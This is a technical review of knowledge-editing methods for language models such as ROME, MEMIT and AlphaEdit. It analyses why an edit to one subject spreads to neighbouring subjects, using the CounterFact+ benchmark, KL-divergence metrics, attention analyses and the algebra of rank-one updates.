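Entrainment means that this quantity is positive, on average, for every word w that appears in c. In CounterFact+, c always contains the new object ("English") and normally doesn't contain the old one ("French"), so it favors the wrong answer in every record. The sentence is also false in every record, and *Llama See, Llama Do* found that false context is more distracting than true context.

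The sentence also has an effect that partly works the other way. In the unedited GPT-J, it widened the average gap between the probabilities of the correct and false objects (the Neighborhood Magnitude) from 0.07 to 0.11, even though fewer prompts passed. The sentence probably indicated what kind of word should come next, which shifted probability from continuations such as "the" to names of languages or cities, including the correct one. The correct object gained most where the model was confident of the answer, but where it was not, the word in the context became more probable than the correct one.

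After a ROME edit, the same gap went from 0.05 to −0.12. On GPT-2 XL it went from 0.04 to −0.38, so the edited model gave the false object a probability 38 percentage points higher than the correct one on average. Ordinary entrainment doesn't produce a reversal like this, since the unedited GPT-2 XL still favored the correct object by 0.08 on the same prompts.

### Measuring the whole distribution

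Neighborhood KL divergence (NKL) compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the edit. With P for the unedited model, P* for the edited model and a sum over every token w in the vocabulary, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues define it as:

NKL = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / P*(w)]

Neighborhood KL divergence is averaged over all neighborhood prompts. It is zero if the edit changed nothing and grows as the model's output distributions before and after the edit move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

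The table works through an invented example. An editor has moved the Louvre to Rome, and the prompt is about another Paris museum.

| Next token | Before, P | After, P* | P × log(P / P*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.45 | +0.173 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.069 |
| Vatican | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.069 |
| All others | 0.25 | 0.15 | +0.128 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.162 |

"Paris" is still more probable than "Rome", so the prompt passes and NS registers no damage. The divergence is about 0.16 nats. (Treating all other tokens as one group makes this a minimum. If the edit changed their relative probabilities too, the true value is higher.)

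The Neighborhood Magnitude reflects the narrower gap between "Paris" and "Rome", but it doesn't include "Vatican". If "Paris" and "Rome" had still ended up at 0.45 and 0.20, but "Vatican" had stayed at 0.05 and the other tokens had risen to a combined 0.30, both older scores would be the same. The divergence would be 0.06 nats, which is 0.10 lower, so NKL detects a difference that the older scores miss.

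NKL weights each token by its probability before the edit, so it rises mainly when the edit makes previously likely words less likely. The fourfold rise in the probability of "Vatican" contributes a negative term, and the positive terms come from the rows that lost probability. If P and P* were swapped in the formula, the total would be 0.21 nats, and "Vatican" would contribute the most.

NKL also has a built-in baseline, because it compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt. On CounterFact+, that prompt includes the sentence about Darrieux for both models. Any effect the sentence has on both models alike doesn't change NKL, so there is no separate fall to subtract.

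NKL doesn't identify which words gained probability. It has the same value for a shift toward "Vatican" as for an equally large shift toward an unrelated word with the same initial probability. Confirming that edits promote words related to the new object, as in the Louvre example, would require listing such words in advance and adding up their probabilities.

Papers from 2026 still use coarser measures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compares the probabilities of the two objects, as the original 2022 score does. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) applies the stricter top-1 rule, on the grounds that comparing two probabilities overestimates an editor's performance. The example prompt would still pass this rule if no single token in the last group were more probable than "Paris".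 *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgments, initially used a measure from the EasyEdit library that checks whether a model's output on neighborhood prompts is the same before and after the edit. This measure gave every method the same score, which hid real differences between them.

### The published divergences

The values below are the NKL results of Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues in millionths (18 stands for 1.8 × 10⁻⁵).

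| Model | Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Constrained fine-tuning | 14 | 14 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | ROME | 1.6 | 25 | 16 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 7.2 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 1.5 | 33 | 22 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 0.29 | 9.0 | 31 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 3.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 3.5 | 18 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 0.92 | 9.9 | 11 |

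ROME and MEMIT change a model's predictions about neighbors far more when the prompt mentions the edited subject, while constrained fine-tuning changes them by a similar amount either way. Because these changes are measured against the unedited model on the same prompts, they are better evidence of a harmful edit than the raw drop in neighborhood score (NS).

Editors can rank differently on the two scores. On GPT-2 XL with the added sentence, MEMIT has a slightly lower divergence than constrained fine-tuning (9.0 against 9.5) but also a lower NS (0.32 against 0.38). This is probably because the two editors moved the distribution by about the same amount, but MEMIT moved more of it toward the false object.

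The absolute values, around 10⁻⁵, are too small to be the sum in the printed formula. Even the mild change in the worked example gave 0.16. For GPT-J, ROME moved the average gap between the correct and false objects by 0.23, from 0.11 to −0.12. If each object is a single token, at least 0.115 of the probability must have moved from some tokens to others. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the average divergence must then be at least 2 × 0.115², or about 0.026 nats, which is almost 1,500 times the printed value.

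The most likely explanation is that the evaluation code averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing, as the formula does. The machine-learning library PyTorch averages KL divergence this way by default. These models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, and 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ times 50,000 is 0.9 nats, a plausible figure for so large a shift. This is unconfirmed, since neither the paper nor the description of the released code in Ecosyste.ms' *specificityplus* mentions averaging. The ratios in the table would be the same either way, because dividing every value by the same number doesn't change them, but the absolute values shouldn't be compared with KL divergences from other papers.

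### What the edited name does in the prompt

ROME's 0.33 does not prove that an edit to Darrieux spreads to Montesquieu, because the prompt also contains her name. At the last token of "Danielle Darrieux", the edited layer writes a vector that promotes "English", which is the intended effect of a ROME edit. That vector is still available when the model reaches the end of the question about Montesquieu, so it can produce the answer even if Montesquieu's own name does not trigger the edit.

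CounterFact+ therefore tests whether the edited subject's vector affects later words. The plain prompts remain the right test of whether a neighbor's own name triggers the edit. Survey researchers call a similar problem an order effect, in which an earlier question changes the answers to a later one. For example, people may rate their own happiness differently after answering questions about a divorce, but that doesn't mean the happiness scale measures divorce.

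A poor result on CounterFact+ is thus compatible with both the entity hypothesis and the string hypothesis. The edit could have changed only a record about Darrieux, and the model could then have applied its contents to the wrong person. Obama's supposed birth in Rome fits this account well, since nothing about his name or his life connects him to the Louvre.

The benchmark's added sentence always contains both the edited name and the new object, so it can't show which of them causes the extra loss. Two more prefixes would separate their effects. One would mention Darrieux without the word "English", for instance in a remark about her films. The other would include "English" without mentioning Darrieux, for instance by stating George Orwell's mother tongue. If the extra loss appears only with the first prefix, the edited name causes it. The hackathon prompt resembles the first prefix because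 it names the Louvre and leaves out Rome, but it is only one prompt.

### Attention to the edited subject

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, looked for the cause inside the network. In a transformer, attention heads pass information between tokens. When the model predicts the next word, each head takes a weighted average of information from the preceding tokens. The weights add up to one, so giving more weight to "Darrieux" leaves less for "Montesquieu".

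Most of their experiments used GPT-J and ROME. They first ran the unedited model on prompts like those in CounterFact+ and replaced some of its internal activations with the edited model's to find which replacements did harm. Replacing six layers of feed-forward output lowered the probability of the correct object by up to 4.59 points, with the main effect near the edited layer, as expected. Replacing attention output at the last token, in the middle and upper layers, lowered it by up to 3.74 points. The full edit lowered it by 5.26. These figures overlap because the attention heads pass on the earlier feed-forward change.

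Next they compared attention before and after editing. The more the edit changed the final token's attention to the edited subject, the higher the probability of the false object (a correlation of 0.55). The correlation was 0.49 for changes in attention to all the other tokens, and the difference is too small to single out the edited subject.

A direct intervention gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues restored the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited model and left the edit in place. On the neighbor prompts, the probability of the false object fell by 54%, and that of the correct one rose by 28.6%. Restoring only the weight from the final token to the last token of the edited name, within a similar window of layers, had nearly the same effect as restoring all of them. So a large part of the damage passes through attention to the edited name. The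 rest must take another route, since almost half of the false object's probability remained.

In the same experiments, the length of the edited vector had almost no correlation (0.01) with the false object's probability on these prompts. This is evidence against the simpler idea that a "loud" edit writes an unusually large vector.

ROME's procedure may explain the excess attention. It searches for a vector that makes the model answer "English" when asked about Darrieux, with various text placed before the question. A separate loss term keeps the model's general idea of her stable. The procedure doesn't penalize a vector for also affecting later questions about other people, and a vector that attracts attention can easily make "English" probable.

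To test this, Wang and colleagues modified ROME so that its search could not exploit changes in attention weights, and made 100 edits in what appears to be GPT-2 XL. About half of the facts were still easy to insert. For these, the score on neighbor prompts with the added sentence rose from 0.16 to 0.40, compared with 0.56 in the unedited model. The other facts were harder to insert, and the edit succeeded for only 71% of them, compared with 98% under ordinary ROME. Ordinary ROME had apparently relied on attention to insert these facts. The sample is small, but the result supports the idea of a shortcut.

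Excess attention also affects other facts about the edited subject. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". On questions of this type, GPT-J's score fell from 0.80 to 0.12 after ROME edits. In effect, an edit meant for one relation had attached its new object to the subject's name for other relations too. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) had concluded, by contrast, that current editors do well at leaving a subject's other attributes unchanged. Different test data may explain some of the disagreement.

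The spread has a limit, however. Wang and colleagues also placed the edit sentence before multiple-choice questions about everyday physical reasoning, whose options don't include the new object. GPT-J's accuracy barely changed, from 74.1% unedited to 74.4% after ROME edits. The edited vector promotes one word, and it does little harm where that word can't be the answer.

### The same test on other models

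Several papers use the added sentence and call it a "distracting neighbor". *Editing Large Language Models* ran such a test on GPT-J, and *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) illustrates it with a prompt that attributes Windows 11 to Google before a question about who developed Office 365. Wang and colleagues' version covers the most models. They used 1,683 facts, half from CounterFact, and had GPT-4 filter out test subjects related to the edited one. The editing methods they tested include PMET, a variant of MEMIT.

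The table shows their results with the same correction as before. The second column gives the unedited model's drop when the sentence is added, and the other columns give each editor's additional drop.

| Model | Fall, unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Llama3 (8 billion) | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
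| Llama2 (13 billion) | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

(Wang and colleagues print two sets of results for MEMIT on GPT-J. One of them matches the Llama3 figures digit for digit on almost every measure and is probably a copying error, so the table uses the other.)

For GPT-J, the extra losses of 0.29 and 0.23 replicate the 2023 results of 0.26 and 0.22 well. The fall in the unedited models is also very steady, but the edits' own contribution varies widely, from 0.06 to 0.42 for ROME.

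Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found tentative signs that edits are more specific in larger models, but warned that the unedited models also improved with size. Across these five models, size doesn't help. The largest has the worst results, and ROME did the least harm in the three Llama-type models, whose sizes differ by a factor of more than ten. Something about the Llama-type models may protect them, or the choice of layer may matter, since Wang and colleagues edited layer 15 of Llama2 and layers 4 or 5 of the others.

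The problem also affects editors that don't write to a key taken from the name. WISE, which keeps edits in a separate side memory, scored 0.67 on plain neighbor prompts in GPT-J but 0.06 on prompts with the added sentence.

The models in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) still cites the attention account as an explanation of specificity failure, but nobody appears to have published the same test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

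### Reducing the attention

Wang and colleagues also propose a fix. While ROME searches for its vector, they penalize any attention head that gives the edited subject more weight than any head in the same layer did before the edit. On GPT-J, this raised the score with the added sentence from 0.30 to 0.49, compared with 0.62 in the unedited model. The share of paraphrases on which the new object was more probable than the old one fell only from 99.6% to 96.4%. But the new object's average probability on those paraphrases fell from 77% to 54%, a drop that is mostly missed by checking only which of the two objects is more probable.

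The penalty helps to show whether the failures on CounterFact+ and on plain neighborhood prompts have the same cause. GPT-NeoX is the best test case because ROME visibly lowered its scores on both. With the added sentence, editing lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.09, and the penalty brought it back to 0.35, recovering more than half of the loss. On the plain prompts, editing lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.73, and the penalty recovered only about a sixth of the loss. Most of the damage to neighbors in prompts that never mention the edited subject must therefore have a different cause.

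## Why does an edit reach a subject it was not aimed at?

If a question about Michel Rocard doesn't mention Danielle Darrieux, an edit to what the model says is her mother tongue can affect the answer only through the changed weights. The model multiplies the same weight matrix by one vector for Rocard and another for Darrieux, so a change to that matrix can alter both results. How much Rocard's result changes depends on what the two vectors have in common, and for ROME a short formula gives the exact amount.

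### A layer as a lookup table

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately using two weight matrices. The first matrix expands the token's current vector, and a nonlinear function then pushes many of the resulting numbers toward zero, producing the key, k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the model adds to the token's vector. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600.

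A single matrix can store many pairs of keys and values. If all the keys are at right angles to one another, W can return the correct value for each. But at most 6,400 keys of this length can be at right angles, and a language model has information about far more subjects. Some keys must overlap, so the value W returns for one is partly mixed with the values for others. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this fuzzy lookup with an ordinary database, which generally requires every key to be unique.

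Every token in a sentence has its own key. ROME uses the key at the last token of the subject's name, the first point at which a model that reads from left to right can combine information from the whole name. When Meng and colleagues restored the feed-forward outputs of about ten consecutive layers at that token in their tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL, the probability of the correct answer rose by 6.6 percentage points on average. Restoring attention outputs there raised it by only 1.6 points. The last token is not always the decisive one, however. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive word was "Mitsubishi", but ROME would still write to the key at "Electric".

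In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found further support for this location in newer models. They broke the internal activity of Qwen3-8B into sparse features, which ideally represent one concept each, and compared the features behind the answers to different prompts. When they counted features at every token, an edited prompt overlapped less with its paraphrases (0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with prompts about neighbors (0.30). When they counted only features at the last token of the subject's name, the overlap was 0.59 with paraphrases and 0.16 with neighbors. But the paraphrases repeat the same name, so this comparison doesn't show whether a different name for the same person would activate similar features.

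The key also depends somewhat on the text before the name, so ROME averages it over about 20 short generated texts that end with the name. These texts don't include the question, so the key identifies Darrieux but not her mother tongue, and questions about her films or birthplace produce much the same key. This may be one reason an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location also affected the answer about its color.

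### Deriving the ROME update

Let k∗ be the key for "Danielle Darrieux" and v∗ the value that leads the model to answer "English". The unedited matrix returns Wk∗, so the edit has to add the difference:

δ = v∗ − Wk∗

ROME looks for a new matrix, Ŵ, that adds all of δ for Darrieux's key and changes the output for other keys as little as possible. A suitable change has the form

Ŵ = W + δuᵀ

where u is a vector as long as a key and ᵀ turns it into a row. For any key k, the output then changes by (uᵀk)δ. The number uᵀk is a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), and it gives the share of δ that this key receives. Mathematicians call such a change "rank one" because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row, uᵀ. Nothing is lost by considering only changes of this form, because the best change to each row of W turns out to be a multiple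 of the same vector.

The only remaining task is to choose u. Darrieux's key must receive the full change, so uᵀk∗ = 1. For the stored keys k₁, k₂ and so on, the shares should be small, so ROME minimizes the sum of their squares:

(uᵀk₁)² + (uᵀk₂)² + … = uᵀCu

Here C is the sum of the matrices kᵢkᵢᵀ. It records how large each entry of a key usually is and which entries tend to be large together. Minimizing uᵀCu while keeping uᵀk∗ at 1 is a standard problem, and its solution is

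u = C⁻¹k∗ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Multiplying this u by k∗ gives 1, as required. The complete update is therefore

Ŵ = W + δ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Meng and colleagues reach the same formula by solving for the whole matrix at once. They assume that training has already fitted W to its stored pairs as closely as possible.

Nobody has a list of the keys a model uses for its facts, so ROME estimates C from 100,000 keys taken from all kinds of words in Wikipedia text, including "the" and "of". It then minimizes the total disturbance across ordinary text. A few French celebrities whose keys lie close to Darrieux's contribute almost nothing to that total, so the update can be optimal by this standard and still considerably change what the model retrieves for them.

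### What another subject receives

For a neighbor with key k, the edited matrix returns

Ŵk = Wk + pδ, with p = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

This p is the overlap coefficient, which Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derive in *Knowledge in Superposition* as part of a formula for long series of edits. The layer's output for the neighbor stays the same if p is 0, changes as much as the output for Darrieux if p is 1, and moves in the opposite direction if p is negative. Since δ is always the same vector, a neighbor with a p between 0 and 1 receives a weaker copy of the change meant for Darrieux, not just random damage.

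To illustrate the formula, suppose each key has only two numbers. Let k∗ = (2, 1), and let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first entry of a key is typically twice as large as the second. Then C⁻¹ has 1/4 and 1 on its diagonal, so C⁻¹k∗ = (0.5, 1) and the denominator is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.

For a neighbor at (2, −1), the numerator is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0, so p = 0. For a neighbor at (2, 0.8), the numerator is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.8, so p = 0.9. The last column below assumes that the layer outputs a single number and that the edit adds 10 to that number for Darrieux.

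| Subject | Key | Cosine with k∗ | p | Added to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darrieux | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| First neighbor | (2, −1) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Second neighbor | (2, 0.8) | 0.997 | 0.9 | 9 |

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Measured this way, the first neighbor's key looks fairly similar to Darrieux's, but the edit doesn't affect that neighbor at all. The similarity comes entirely from the first entry, which is large in most keys and so does little to distinguish one subject from another. C⁻¹ gives this entry less weight, which is equivalent to dividing the first entry of every key by 2, its typical size. Darrieux's key becomes (1, 1) and the first neighbor's becomes (1, −1), which are at right angles. Statisticians call this rescaling whitening.

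To predict where a ROME edit will spread, an investigator should therefore compare whitened keys, since raw similarity can be misleading. Hu and colleagues computed the angles between keys for 128 CounterFact subjects in Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. In the last layer, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, with a long tail of pairs at smaller or larger angles, while the raw keys showed no tendency toward right angles. Hu and colleagues conclude that language models tend to store facts in separate directions but lack the capacity to separate them fully. The cluster is weak evidence for this, because randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. The tail matters more for specificity, because it means that an edit can leave most subjects almost untouched and still affect a few strongly, which an average over neighbors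 can hide.

Overlap isn't symmetric either. Editing the second neighbor instead would change the denominator from 2 to 1.64, so Darrieux would receive 1.8 / 1.64, or about 110% of the change. So a test that edits one subject and checks another may give a different result if the two subjects are swapped.

After many edits, a neighbor receives the sum of its shares, p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + …, with one term for each edit. Hu and colleagues state that this interference grows in proportion to the number of edits and eventually ruins the model. Proportional growth is the worst case. If 2,000 edits each had an overlap of 0.01 and all pushed in the same direction, the total would be 20 times a single full change. If their signs were random, the total would typically be about 0.45 of a full change. Either would be a serious disturbance, even though each overlap alone looks negligible.

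### The two requirements on keys

The quantity p describes the output of one layer, but the answer also depends on everything after that layer. As an approximation, suppose later layers pass the change on in proportion. If the full change δ raises the log-odds of "English" over "French" by g, then the log-odds for a question whose subject has overlap p shift by pg. This shift is Δ(n), which differs between the entity and string hypotheses.

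Yan and colleagues use a similar simplification to state two requirements. For robustness, every key that belongs to the edited entity must overlap with k∗ enough to produce the new answer. For specificity, every other key must overlap with k∗ so little that the old answer still outranks the new one.

Suppose "French" leads "English" by 3 in log-odds for both Darrieux and Rocard before the edit. The edit should put "English" ahead by at least 2.3 for Darrieux, which gives it a probability of at least 90% if only those two answers are possible, and leave "French" ahead for Rocard. Darrieux's log-odds must therefore shift by at least 5.3, and Rocard's by less than 3. With g = 10, every key for Darrieux needs an overlap of at least 0.53, and Rocard's must be below 0.30.

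A stronger edit doesn't resolve the conflict, because it lowers both thresholds by the same factor. With g = 20, Darrieux's keys need an overlap of only 0.265, but Rocard's limit falls to 0.15. The edit therefore reaches more distant keys for Darrieux, but also more distant neighbors. Yan and colleagues found that ROME writes values much longer than the ones they replace in LLaMA-2 7B, and they suggest that these values may affect unrelated subjects with nearby keys. Wang and colleagues' finding that the length of the edited vector hardly mattered doesn't test this idea, because their prompts mentioned the edited subject.

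Yan and colleagues measure similarity by the numerator of p alone, kᵀC⁻¹k∗, and multiply it by v∗ instead of δ. Their bounds have the right general form but aren't exact limits for a ROME edit. The upper bound is stricter than necessary because it assumes that the edit pushes the neighbor's answer in the worst possible direction.

One fixed key may be unable to meet both requirements. In the two-number example, suppose Darrieux's name produces the key (2, 1) in one context and (2, −0.2) in another, and a neighbor's key is (2, 0.4), halfway between them. After an edit at (2, 1), these keys receive shares of 1, 0.4 and 0.7 respectively. With g = 10, the edit is too weak for Darrieux in the second context and too strong for the neighbor. Changing u can't fix this, because the neighbor's share is always the average of the other two. If both of Darrieux's keys receive at least 0.53, so does the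 neighbor's. Such arrangements are much easier to avoid when keys have thousands of entries, but they are still possible.

Keys for the same subject vary. When Yan and colleagues put 512 tokens of unrelated text before a subject's name in LLaMA-2, the overlap with the original key fell to between 0.2 and 0.9, and rewording the name often lowered it further. They also found unrelated passages whose keys were very close to those of CounterFact subjects.

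Their remedy is a small trained adapter that moves other keys for the edited subject toward k∗ and is meant to leave all other keys unchanged. It made edits carry over to more rewordings but usually lowered specificity. On CounterFact, ROME's specificity in LLaMA2-7B fell only from 96.1 to 94.6. With EMMET, a version of ROME for batches of edits, specificity in Qwen2-7B fell from 92.5 to 76.4. Moving a subject's keys closer together doesn't guarantee that its neighbors' keys stay away from them.

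### How other editors spread a change

Liu and colleagues point out that any change ΔW to the second matrix has the same effect as adding the vector ΔWk to the layer's output, where k is the subject's key. The edit's effect on a neighbor therefore depends on the neighbor's key. Editing methods differ in which similarities between keys cause an edit to spread.

MEMIT uses nearly the same formula as ROME but doesn't require the edited key to receive the full change. It balances the error on new facts against the disturbance to old ones, with a parameter λ weighting the old ones (Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value). For a single edit in one layer, this tradeoff reduces every key's share of the change by the same factor. If the weighted matrix for old keys is C from the example, Darrieux receives 2/3 of the change and the second neighbor receives 0.6, which is still 0.9 of Darrieux's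 share. A larger λ weakens the edit everywhere but doesn't make it more selective. In a batch of edits, each neighbor receives a mixture of the changes meant for all the edited subjects.

MEMIT divides the change roughly equally among several layers, so the share of the edit that reaches a neighbor is approximately the neighbor's average overlap with the edited subject across those layers, measured in each layer at the last token of the name. A chance similarity in one layer therefore does less damage, but if the similarity persists through all the layers, the edit spreads as before.

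Ordinary fine-tuning has no correction for typical keys. For each token t in the training sentence, let kₜ be its key and gₜ the direction in which the layer's output would increase the error. A gradient step of size η changes the matrix to

W − η(g₁k₁ᵀ + g₂k₂ᵀ + …)

and so changes the output for another key k by −η times the sum of (kₜᵀk)gₜ. The plain dot product kₜᵀk decides how much each term contributes. If only the last token of the name mattered, the first neighbor in the example would receive 60% of Darrieux's change, compared with nothing under ROME.

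The sum also includes the other words in the sentence. After fine-tuning on "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", part of the change attaches to the keys at "tongue" and "is", and questions about other people's mother tongues produce similar keys there. In an example from Liu and colleagues, prompts about the native languages of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and Arend Lijphart both activated features that promote the names of languages, and these features weren't active within either man's name. Fine-tuning could therefore spread an edit through the wording of the question, which may help explain why it lowered the scores of so many neighbors in 2022.

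This formula describes a single plain gradient step. The fine-tuning baseline of Meng and colleagues takes several steps with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the change to each weight, and constrained fine-tuning and MEND modify the change further. These editors may depart from the formula, but the effect of their weight changes on the neighbor still depends on the neighbor's activations.

In AlphaEdit, Fang and colleagues protect stored facts with a matrix P, which keeps only those directions of an update that the stored keys hardly use. For a single edit, a neighbor's share relative to the edited subject is then

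(k∗ᵀPk) / (k∗ᵀPk∗)

which is the formula for p with P in place of C⁻¹. ROME gives common directions less weight, while AlphaEdit gives them none.

The table below shows the results of applying these rules to the example, with a third neighbor added at (3, 0). Its values hold if AlphaEdit protects the first entry completely and the gradient step involves only the last token of the name. All shares are relative to Darrieux's.

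| Editor | Neighbor at (2, −1) | Neighbor at (2, 0.8) | Neighbor at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient step | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| ROME, or MEMIT in one layer | 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| AlphaEdit | −1 | 0.80 | 0 |

AlphaEdit fully protects the third neighbor, whose key lies entirely in the protected direction. It hardly helps the second, and it moves the first as far as it moves Darrieux, but in the opposite direction. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only keys that lie in the protected directions, and a neighbor's key may lie partly outside them.

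The protection is also approximate. Fang and colleagues estimate the stored keys from 100,000 Wikipedia samples. These keys probably use every direction at least slightly, so protecting them completely would leave no room for an edit. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the stored keys use it, is at most 0.01. The edit can be written only if the edited subject's key extends into these directions.

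This helps explain why AlphaEdit reduces bleedover without eliminating it. When Liu and colleagues tested several editors on CounterFact after 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit's specificity was 74.50 in Qwen3-8B and 45.85 in Llama3.1-8B, while MEMIT's was below 1 in both. A broken model would score about 50 on the usual Neighborhood Score, so these results probably come from a stricter measure and aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

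Some editors avoid gradual spread by applying a change only when an activation passes a threshold. GRACE stores each edit separately and uses it if the current activation is close enough to a stored one. In the same tests on Llama3.1-8B, it left neighboring subjects almost unaffected, with a specificity of 99.80, but only 1.00% of paraphrases gave the new answer. SCAN, the editor that Liu and colleagues propose, compares sets of features instead and scored 95.10 for specificity and 86.70 for paraphrases. A better measure of similarity can therefore ease the conflict between sparing neighbors and covering paraphrases, at least when the paraphrases keep the subject's name.

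### What makes two keys similar

The algebra shows that an edit to one subject also affects others with similar keys, but it doesn't show why their keys are similar. All the layers before a key help produce it, and they may give two people similar keys because their names share tokens, because the model has learned similar things about them, or for both reasons.

If the entity hypothesis about Darrieux is right, p is high for any name the model connects with her and close to zero for other people's names. If the string hypothesis is right, p is higher the more closely a name's spelling resembles hers, whoever it refers to. A ROME edit would follow the same formula in either case, so we can't tell which hypothesis is right from its spread to subjects with similar keys.

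The same gap affects CounterFact's choice of neighbors, which assumes that subjects sharing a fact are close in the model's activations and therefore more exposed to an edit. The algebra supports the step from closeness to exposure if "close" means a high p, but it doesn't support the step from a shared fact to closeness. Michel Rocard shares a mother tongue with Darrieux, but only a measurement can show whether her key overlaps more with his than with the key of an English politician or of someone whose name looks like hers.

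## Does the spread follow shared names or shared meaning?

To find out whether similar names or similar knowledge makes two keys alike, researchers need pairs of subjects with only one of these similarities, but most published pairs have both.

### Overlap in the first layer

Hu and colleagues give the longest list of pairs. They took 128 CounterFact records that all their models completed correctly and computed the overlap coefficient p for every pair of subjects. Their appendix lists the 20 largest values in the first layer (layer 0) of GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large and of GPT-J.

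Hu and colleagues' main example is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. They put the overlap above 0.95 in all four models, but the values they list range from 0.87 to 1.00, depending on the model and which man is the edited subject. They also say that if an edit in this layer changed Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model would also answer "French" for Bukovsky. They don't report how many such edits they tried or how far the probabilities moved, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the formula than as a measurement of bleedover.

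For each of seven pairs, the table shows the overlap in the direction where it is larger. A ≤ means the pair isn't among the model's top 20, so its overlap can't exceed the smallest in that list.

| Pair | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Patrick Rambaud, Pierre Trabaud | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
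| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Windows 8.1, Mac OS X 10.1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Windows 2000, Windows Vista | 0.68 | ≤0.53 | ≤0.35 | ≤0.07 |
| Windows 2000, Honda S2000 | ≤0.61 | ≤0.53 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Honda CBX, Final Fantasy X | ≤0.61 | ≤0.53 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that pairs with high overlap are closely related in meaning. Rambaud and Trabaud are both native French speakers, Ulyanov and Nekrasov both spoke Russian, and the fourth pair is two operating systems. Hu and colleagues find this last pair striking because the systems come from rival manufacturers.

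They don't discuss the possibility that the overlap is high simply because both names end in the same token. The names in each of the first four pairs share an ending ("-ovsky", "-baud", "-ov" and ".1"). The key comes from the last token of the name, and in the first layer the model has done little to combine that token with the words before it.

For GPT-J, this inference is close to certain because of how the model is built. In GPT-2, the attention part of each layer runs before the feed-forward part, so even the first key can contain some information about earlier words. GPT-J runs the two parts in parallel on the same input. In the first layer, that input is the vector for the current token, so the key depends only on the last token of the name. Two names with the same last token therefore have identical keys and an overlap of exactly 1, whatever they refer to. An edit to Windows 8.1 in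 this layer would change the layer's output for Python 3.1 by the same amount.

This also explains a gap in GPT-J's list, where fourteen of the 20 values are 1.00 and the next is 0.13. The fourteen values come from seven pairs, each counted in both directions, and the two names in each pair end in the same letters. The 0.13 belongs to Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, which also end in the same characters, but GPT-J's tokenizer treats a preceding space as part of a token, so "2000" after a space and "2000" after the letter S are different tokens. Honda CBX and Final Fantasy X differ in the same way. Hu and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that larger models make finer distinctions between facts.

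Shared meaning can't explain an overlap of 1.00 in this layer, because a key that depends only on the last token contains no information about which Vladimir is meant. Shared meaning could still contribute in the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Small, Windows 2000 and Windows Vista have an overlap of 0.68 despite their different last tokens, and they share both a maker and a first word. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-J, Windows 2000 overlaps more with a Honda sports car than with Windows Vista.

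None of this shows what happens in an ordinary edit, because ROME normally writes to layer 5 of GPT-J, where earlier layers could have added information about the rest of the name to the key. Hu and colleagues note that the overlapping pairs change from layer to layer. Overlap is concentrated in a few pairs in the early layers and spreads across more pairs in later ones, which they attribute to later layers representing meaning. That would fit a shift from names to meaning as the model processes the text, but they don't list the overlapping pairs.

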